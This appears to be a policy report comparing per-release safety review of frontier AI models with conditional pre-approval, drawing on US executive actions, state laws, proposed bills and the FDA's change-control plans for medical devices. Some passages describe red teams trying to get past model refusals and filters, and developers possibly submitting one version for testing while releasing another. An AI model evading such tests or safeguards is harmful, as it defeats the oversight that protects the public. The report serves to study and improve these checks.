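# Pre-approving AI releases under agreed conditions, compared with reviewing each release

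## How AI releases are reviewed today

Under conditional pre-approval, a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) releases, a reviewer sets conditions in advance, and a developer may release any future version of a system that meets them without a new review. The usual alternative is per-release review, a safety assessment of each version before its release. In late 2026, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, use per-release review, and the US government has begun to take part in it. Any case for a faster route depends on how that review works, who does it and how long it takes.

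### What counts as a release

A release makes a new or changed AI model or system available to people outside the team that built it. A developer can release a newly trained model, or update an existing one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A developer can also connect an unchanged model to new tools, such as a web browser or an environment where the model can run the code it writes. A model that could previously only describe a cyberattack may then be able to carry one out.

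Giving more people access to a model is also a release, even if the software stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave access to a controlled group of companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, as Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (2026). In June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered its GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of customers and described this as a step towards wider availability within weeks, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Each such step changes who could misuse the model, so a model found safe enough for a few vetted security teams may not be safe enough for everyone.

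### What a review contains

Capability tests come first. They measure what the model could do if someone used it to cause harm or if it acted on its own, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testers often use a version whose safeguards the developer has weakened or removed, because a model that refuses a request may still have the ability to carry it out, and someone could find a way around the refusal. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes this practice in government evaluations.

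Safeguard tests examine the version of the model that customers will get. Red teams act as attackers, trying to persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse or to get past the filters around it. A filter that can be bypassed is a more serious problem if capability tests show that the model can do a lot of damage, for example by writing working attacks.

The developer then publishes a system card, which accompanies the release and reports the tests and their results. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model as planned, add safeguards, restrict it to a narrower group or hold it back.

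Testing has become harder as companies sell models as agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator will find only by reading the whole sequence of actions. There is no standard process yet for reviewing those actions.

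### The developer's own review

Developers run most of these tests themselves and make the release decision. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this can make the company that built a model the main judge of its safety.

A voluntary pact now adds some outside checking. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories were the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists them. The one-page text, which a law firm summarises in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

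- internal monitoring of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The auditor's task is to check whether a company's controls work as intended, not to judge whether a particular model should be released.

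### Testing by the US government

The federal government's specialist testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Every major US frontier developer now takes part in voluntary testing before release, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

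The agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, with help from specialists at other agencies. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That count includes both released and unreleased models, so it does not show what share of releases CAISI tested in advance.

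The centre's position has since weakened. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

### The procedure under Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a separate process on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The order is a response to models such as Mythos and covers one kind of danger, "advanced cyber capabilities", which it does not define. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes how the process works.

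The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access so they can repair their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Participation is voluntary at every step, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

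The 30-day period therefore ends at the release to partners. General release comes later, and the order sets no length for the stage in between.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Critics, including the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), object to the secrecy.

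Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through people whom officials briefed. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had used it, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to their final form as possible. This makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get, but it also pushes them into the last weeks before a launch, when a delay would harm the developer most.

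The government has at times had more influence than the order's voluntary terms suggest. In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, a Commerce Department directive had led Anthropic to take two new models offline. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could have the latest models early. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. That is legally correct, but a developer whose first customers need the administration's consent may notice little difference during the early-access period.

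### What state law requires at release

Two state laws require some AI developers to publish information about a model when they release it. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a very similar duty on large developers.

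Neither law requires a developer to wait for a state official's approval, so it can report and release on the same day. SB 53 binds a company to the safety commitments it has published, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the gap it describes is real. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam reports in *United States*.

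SB 53 also leaves open how large a change must be to count as substantial. A fine-tuned update or a new set of tools might or might not qualify, and the developer makes the initial decision. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fill that gap. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's July 2026 version would give a Commerce Department under secretary 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications of a model.

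### What approval before release would mean

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would replace the voluntary arrangements with a licence. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, independent verification organisations would do the testing, and a developer would need approval before releasing such a model. At present a developer may release a model unless someone finds a reason and a legal power to stop it, whereas under MONITOR an unfinished review would be enough to prevent the release.

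Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description of June and July 2026, but unlike the executive order, a statutory licence would cover developers who decline to volunteer.

Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from a bipartisan group of House members. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external use. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA review each new version of the most powerful models for 30 days, extendable once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI that could not block a release. A developer could release its model once a deadline had passed, even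 if CAISI had not finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a review would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. None of these proposals is law, and on 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas might make it into final legislation.

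### Release pace and the dispute over review time

One draft of the executive order in May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model before launch, while some AI companies preferred closer to 14, according to people involved in the discussions who spoke to Gold and Holmes. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, saying he thought the order "gets in the way". The version he signed twelve days later shortened the period to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also records the change.

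Why a few weeks matter so much becomes clearer next to a release calendar. Anthropic announced new models on six dates in 2025:

| Model | Date in 2025 | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | – |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October | 16 |
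| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 40 |

Every gap between these releases is shorter than 90 days. If each of these models had gone through a 90-day review, three of them would have been under review at once for most of September. With 30-day reviews, two would have overlapped for about two weeks, and with 14-day reviews, none would have. The spacing in 2026 looks similar where the dates are public. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and its successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June.

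The calculation may overstate the burden, because the order applies only to models above the NSA's threshold, and a small model like Haiku 4.5 might well fall below it. A developer can also run its own tests during the government's 30-day window, so not all of that time is necessarily extra delay. But the table counts only new models with their own names. It leaves out other releases, such as fine-tuned updates, new tools and expansions to wider audiences, and a rule requiring review of each one would make the queue far longer.

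OpenAI has objected to making the process it went through in June the long-term default. Reviewing each release would also be difficult for an office with $10 million a year, which would have to repeat much of the same work for versions that may differ only slightly. The practical appeal of granting approval in advance is that one review could cover several later versions, which would reduce the developer's wait and the reviewer's repeated work.

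## What conditional pre-approval is, and the argument for it

In conditional pre-approval, a reviewer fully examines one version of a system, called the reference version, and decides at the same time which later versions may be released and on what terms. A later version may then be released if its changes and uses are within the permitted range, a verifier has confirmed that it meets every trigger, and the approval is still valid. Otherwise it needs its own review.

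US and EU law already contain something like conditional pre-approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a medical device, and the EU's AI Act exempts some changes that the provider planned from the start. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that both describe future versions of a system before those versions exist. No regulator or company is known to apply a complete conditional pre-approval scheme to frontier models.

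### The seven parts

A complete scheme settles seven things in advance. The table shows them for an invented company that sells a coding assistant. A regulator has fully reviewed the January version, and the company wants to release an update every month for the rest of the year.

| Part | What it settles | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Which changes and uses the approval covers | More training of the same model on programming data, with the same tools and customers and no internet access |
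| Triggers | What must be true of a version before release | A cyberattack score no more than 5 points above January's 30 out of 100; testers get past its refusals in at most 2% of attempts |
| Test method | How to measure each trigger | Tasks the developer has never seen, a fixed number of attempts, and no safeguards during the cyberattack test |
| Verifier | Who decides that a version meets the triggers | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and the company pays |
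| Duty to notify | What the developer must report, and when | Test results five working days before release; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Expiry | When the approval lapses | 31 December |
| Grounds for withdrawal | What allows the regulator to end it early | A serious incident, false results, or evidence that the tests miss a danger |

The February update scores 31 on the cyberattack test, and testers get past its refusals in 1% of attempts. The company releases it after the five days' notice, and the regulator does not reopen its analysis. The March update scores 38 and fails. The company can retrain it or ask for a full review, where it can argue that 38 is harmless. The April update passes both tests but comes with a web browser. It is still outside the permitted range, because the regulator's analysis assumed a system without internet access.

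In June an academic shows that a cheap add-on program raises the January version's score from 30 to 60. The June update is no worse than the previous one, but the regulator withdraws the approval because the original score didn't measure what the system could do.

Comparing every update with January matters because, if each could instead score 5 points more than the previous month's, the eleven updates from February to December could raise the score from 30 to 85 without any of them failing. The approval also saves work. Eleven 30-day reviews would add up to 330 days of reviewing, whereas the approval requires one full review and eleven short rounds of testing.

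Loose drafting can undo all this. For example, an unfinished test has to count as a failed one. A deadline clause like the one in OpenAI's proposal for government evaluation would instead approve a release automatically if an understaffed verifier ran out of time. The duty to notify needs equally careful wording. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report.

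### Ideas that resemble it

A rule can exempt small updates, as California's SB 53 does for its transparency reports. Government agencies also have to decide which updates to their own AI systems are small enough to exempt. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that requiring full public procedure for every adjustment would freeze deployment, while requiring none would let an agency effectively change a rule without the process that makes it legitimate. It proposes judging each update by its substance, for instance by whether it changes which factors drive the system's outputs.

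Under such an exemption, nobody has to test an update that falls below the threshold. Conditional pre-approval can cover a large change, as long as the reviewer foresaw it and the verifier tests the result. It can also exclude a very small change, such as connecting the coding assistant to a browser, which might take an engineer an afternoon.

Another approach is to approve the developer instead of the product. The FDA tried this in a pilot that pre-certified software companies. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a licensed verifier would continuously assess a developer's safety framework and governance. But a well-run company can still train a model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks. Conditional pre-approval applies to one reference version and its described successors, however good the company's record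 is.

Periodic reports, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, cover all of a company's models together, so they can give outsiders a better picture of its total risk than a system card for a single model. But they do not set a test that the company's next model must pass.

Conditional pre-approval is most easily confused with the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer or regulator commits in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability (the tripwire), the developer will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place.

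Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. The developer must also store the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

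Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability soon would get safeguards soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive would have agreed to little more than some testing. Karnofsky also admits that the method suits dangers that people can identify and prevent in advance. It works poorly for harm that builds up through many small incidents. Conditional pre-approval has the same weakness because its triggers also have to be chosen beforehand.

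When its condition is met, an if-then commitment usually requires safeguards or a halt, whereas conditional pre-approval lets the release go ahead.

### Turning a tripwire into permission

A tripwire that stops models with a certain capability does not justify releasing every model without it. A model that cannot help anyone build a weapon may still be dangerous in some other way.

An early version of OpenAI's safety policy, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, allowed deployment only for models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. A model needed such a rating to be released, but the rating did not guarantee release. Conditional pre-approval does guarantee release within the permitted range, so the reviewer has to find a set of triggers that together cover every danger that matters there. This is much harder than naming one capability that should stop a release.

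Companies have made a similar change in their own policies. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes one framework that originally ruled out external release of any model with a "high" risk rating. A later version allows deployment if the company has defined, implemented and validated enough safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Much now depends on who validates those safeguards. The company disclosed the revision in its change log.

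The reversal also shifts the burden of proof, which in principle makes a permission trigger stricter than a tripwire. A tripwire has no effect until someone shows that the model has the dangerous capability, so weak tests or missing evidence favour release. Under a permission trigger, the developer must produce the evidence before the model can be released.

In practice, the developer can't prove that a capability is absent. A model that fails a test might pass with different prompts, further fine-tuning or better tools, and the primer concludes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. A usable trigger therefore has to require less than proof, such as a score below 35 on a named test after a stated amount of effort to get the model's best performance. Once the developer has shown that, anyone who still objects must show that the test misses something,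 and may have only a few days to do it. In a per-release review, the reviewer can instead raise a new concern and require the developer to answer it.

A low score on an easy test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a low score on a hard one. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a model that can't answer basic questions about biology almost certainly can't guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Once models can answer those questions, the test no longer separates the safe models from the dangerous ones, because a model that passes may or may not be able to give that guidance.

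For that stage he proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice within about a year. One would test whether the model can guide an amateur through every step of a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the real capability, but no practical test would be left to find out, and he thinks developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

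This suggests leaving a gap between the score that permits a release and the score that stops one. The coding assistant's trigger is 35. If the regulator also set a tripwire at 60, versions scoring between the two would get a full review. Without the gap, a one-point difference on an imperfect test would determine whether a version was released automatically or halted.

### Salvador's certification proposal

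The most detailed plan for agreeing on release conditions in advance is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft, and it would apply to models that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When Salvador wrote, no existing model had been trained with that much computation. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve a project at each of a series of gates before it could continue.

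Before training, the developer would have to describe the model and its security, and predict, with margins of error, how capable the model would be at several points during training. The regulator would compare these predictions with test results as training went on. If the model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to revise its predictions and might have to strengthen security. In an extreme case, the regulator could pause the training.

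While the model was training, the regulator and the developer would write two documents. The certification basis, written mainly by the regulator, would list the requirements for release. The project-specific certification plan, written mainly by the developer, would set out the tests, schedules and procedures for showing that the model met each requirement. The plan should make clear that successful tests would satisfy the whole list. Both sides would thus commit to a standard of proof before they had the final results.

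The developer would then run the tests. The regulator would repeat a sample of them, with full access to the model, and could add tests of its own. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card listing the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment would be illegal.

Salvador's plan is still a form of per-release review, although it has clear triggers, an agreed test method, an independent verifier, inspections, and provisions for suspending or revoking a certificate. Meeting every listed requirement does not lead automatically to release, because a board then meets to judge whether the model is ready as a whole.

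The plan comes closest to conditional pre-approval in how it treats fine-tuning after certification. A developer fixing a newly discovered safety problem would notify the regulator. If the change was significant enough, a sample of the tests would be repeated, but the model could generally stay in use in the meantime. Before certification, the same kind of change would require repeating a large sample of the tests first. However, the plan does not define a permitted range for changes after certification, and certificates would not need regular renewal.

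That may have seemed reasonable when developers released a new generation every one or two years, as Salvador assumed, but releases now come far more often. The aviation model offers little help with frequent updates. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the FAA's production certificates allow a manufacturer to build duplicates of an approved design. An updated AI model is a changed product, so approval of the original is weaker evidence about it.

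### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals contain other parts of the scheme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring companies to notify the government of large training runs, and perhaps eventually requiring a regulator's approval for particular runs. That approval would come early but cover only one run at a time. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government's testing centre require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. Such a limit could define a permitted range, though the draft would use it to slow development.

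*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes digital certificates for high-risk AI. Each would state where and how a system may operate, any conditions on its use, an expiry date and whether the regulator has revoked it. Software could check the conditions, so a hospital or an insurer could find out whether a system was authorised without relying on the seller's word. But each certificate is for a described deployment, and the proposal does not say how later versions would be authorised. *SAGE* (2026), a technical design for controlling generative AI systems, ties each permission to an exact model and set of tools. Any material change cancels the permission until the system has been evaluated again.

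*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes the nearest technical equivalent for language models. Before training an update, the developer declares which kinds of input the update is supposed to affect, such as medical questions. The developer then publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code calculated from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. This prevents the developer from seeing what changed and then claiming to have intended it. The declared set of inputs must also be reasonably small, since a developer that declared every possible input could never fail.

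After training, an auditor gives the old and new models the same inputs from outside the declared area and counts how often their decisions differ. Usama and Qadir call this rate the leakage:

leakage = P(the two models decide differently | the input is outside the declared area)

The update receives a certificate if the auditor can show, at a stated confidence level, that leakage is below a limit such as 5%. The test doesn't require the correct answers, because it only compares the models with each other.

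When the researchers used ordinary training to make models specialise in a subject or follow a new policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. Training the new model to match the old one's decisions on other inputs brought many updates under the 5% limit, but only for multiple-choice questions and similar tasks. In open-ended chat, no update earned a certificate. Even the unchanged model gave substantially different answers 11–21% of the time when the researchers processed its inputs in different batches.

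The certificate shows where an update changed the model's decisions, but not whether the changes were safe. It could help enforce a permitted range, but a scheme would still need triggers for the dangers themselves. None of these proposals combines all seven parts for frontier models.

### The argument in four premises

The case for conditional pre-approval rests on four premises:

1. A reviewer can foresee future changes well enough to analyse them in advance.
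2. The triggers track risk, so a version that meets them is about as safe as one that would pass a fresh review.
3. Someone independent of the developer can verify that a version meets them.
4. An identifiable party remains responsible for each release, and someone outside the developer can still stop it.

If all four are true, a fresh review of every version would mostly repeat earlier work, and the reviewer could spend that time on releases outside the permitted range. Conditions agreed months before a launch are also harder to bend to meet the launch date than a judgement made in the final weeks, and the developer can see from them which safeguards to start building.

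The premise about foresight requires the reviewer only to set limits on what updates may do, not to predict each one. That seems realistic for a monthly round of training on similar data, but much less so for a new model built from scratch. The results from Usama and Qadir give reason for caution even in the easier case, because a developer's description of an update's purpose may be a poor guide to what it changes. If foresight turns out to be limited, the reviewer can narrow the permitted range, in which case the scheme saves less work but need not become dangerous.

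A mistake about the triggers is worse, because unsafe versions would be released with official approval. A release can proceed without a fresh judgement only if its triggers are specific enough for a verifier to check, but specific requirements leave gaps. Salvador warns that a highly specific list can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety, and suggests that early requirements should lean towards broad principles. But someone has to interpret a broad principle for each new version, which brings back much of the review that pre-approval was meant to replace. Using a forecast of harm as the trigger, instead of a test score, would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide which harms to forecast.

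Independent verification matters because developers have a strong incentive to pass. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI developer could similarly submit one version for testing and release another, which Salvador counts among the hardest enforcement problems. The verifier would need a way to confirm that the released version is the one that was tested. *SAGE* includes such a check before a system goes into service, but it does not settle who should run the check or who pays them.

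Conditional pre-approval makes responsibility harder to assign because it divides the decision among several people. The reviewer approved a description of future versions, the verifier confirmed some test results, and the developer released a model that met the agreed conditions. If that model causes harm, each of them can point to the others. There also has to be a power to stop a release that meets every agreed condition, since the most worrying failure is a danger that nobody thought to test for. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act contains roughly this power. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

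## The working model in medical devices

The FDA already gives conditional pre-approval for changes to some medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that AI devices authorised in 2024 had waited a median of 162 days. At that pace, a company that retrained its software every six months would have an application pending for most of the year.

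The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress authorised them in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's detailed guidance on the plans for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), is not binding. The 2022 law is binding, and under it a change consistent with an authorised plan does not need a new application.

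### What a plan contains

A plan has three interlocking parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). One of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive care monitor, shows what each part does. The monitor reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

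The description of modifications sets the permitted range by listing the planned changes and how the device should perform after each one. For the monitor, the planned change is a lower false-alarm rate with little or no loss of sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the software detects). The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or the software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends keeping to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

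The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the way the update reaches users. The people developing the new version must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

The protocol also contains the plan's triggers, which the FDA calls acceptance criteria. A new version of the monitor must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate than the original device, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's. The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent version, which helps stop small losses from adding up over many updates.

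If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. But the manufacturer investigates the cause itself, so a company under pressure to release an update has some room to explain away a bad result.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the software will work less well for some groups of patients. It must also cover the changes in combination, because two updates that are safe separately may interfere with each other.

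### From authorisation to update

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Before it authorises them, its conclusion about the device's safety and effectiveness must cover every change in the plan. It can ask for revisions, and if problems remain, it may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Public summaries should describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

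When a new version is ready, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that its staff followed the protocol exactly. It then records this check in its own quality system, updates the device's labelling, informs users as the plan requires and releases the new version. The FDA doesn't see the test results before release. If the manufacturer later applies for some other change, it must summarise the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate.

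The manufacturer therefore does its own verification, so a PCCP lacks the independent check proposed in the argument for conditional pre-approval. The FDA relies on record-keeping rules, inspections and penalties instead. The guidance does not set an expiry date for plans either, although a manufacturer that wants to change its plan generally has to apply again.

The law limits how far an unreviewed update can influence later approvals. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised, before any updates under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

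### Changes that need a new application

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. In general, it should also not change the indications for use, which are the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. The FDA believes it would struggle to judge most such changes in advance. It is more open to changes that improve accuracy on the same task, add new sources of the same kind of data, or improve performance for a group of patients the device already covers.

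Some changes are acceptable for one device but not another, depending on the risks. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those updates and discuss them with the agency early.

The FDA's invented examples show where the limits might fall:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
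| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms | A claim that it predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for healthcare providers | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| X-ray software that checks feeding tubes | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
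| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, if the manufacturer can't use the reference standard in its protocol |

The manufacturer retrains the monitor's software to improve its sensitivity and finds that the new version can also predict when a patient will become unstable. That could save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can advertise them. A similar rule would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use.

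The ventilator example is even stricter. The manufacturer loses the right to release the update without review because it departs from the protocol, even though it has a practical reason for doing so and the plan covers the change.

### Departures from the plan

If a manufacturer does not follow its plan, its device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court for an injunction. A manufacturer can skip a planned change, or submit it for ordinary review, without breaking the rules.

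The FDA can act only if it learns of the problem. It expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after an update, and a plan may include conditions for going back to an earlier version. But the agency's main database of safety problems is poorly suited to detecting software that slowly becomes less accurate. As Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS*, gradual deterioration does not count as an adverse event, so manufacturers have no event to report.

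### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and doctors sometimes need to remove lung tissue to tell them apart. Fibresolve analyses a chest CT scan and indicates whether the patient is likely to have IPF. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for later changes.

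*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath. If these details are missing, the software falls back on version 1. Adding a network is a large technical change, but the software is still used to answer the same question about the same kind of patient.

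The plan required version 2 to meet the endpoints set for the original device: a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly identifies as not having it. Version 2 also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is not much worse than the old one. The plan set the margin at 10 percentage points, so for both sensitivity and specificity the requirement was:

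lower confidence limit of (version 2 − version 1) > −10 percentage points

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients, which provided a good standard for judging the software's answers. The researchers also looked separately at the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the more detailed kind that Fibresolve is meant to use.

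| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with detailed scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with detailed scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Both lower limits are well above −10, so version 2 passed.

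The evidence that version 2 is better is weak. The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed about only ten of the 300 patients, and that version 2 was right about eight of them. Among the patients with detailed scans, version 2 detected only one more of the 40 IPF cases than version 1 did. Neither version was much help for patients whose lungs still worked well. Both detected only 11.8% of the IPF cases in that group, which are also the hardest for doctors to identify from scans.

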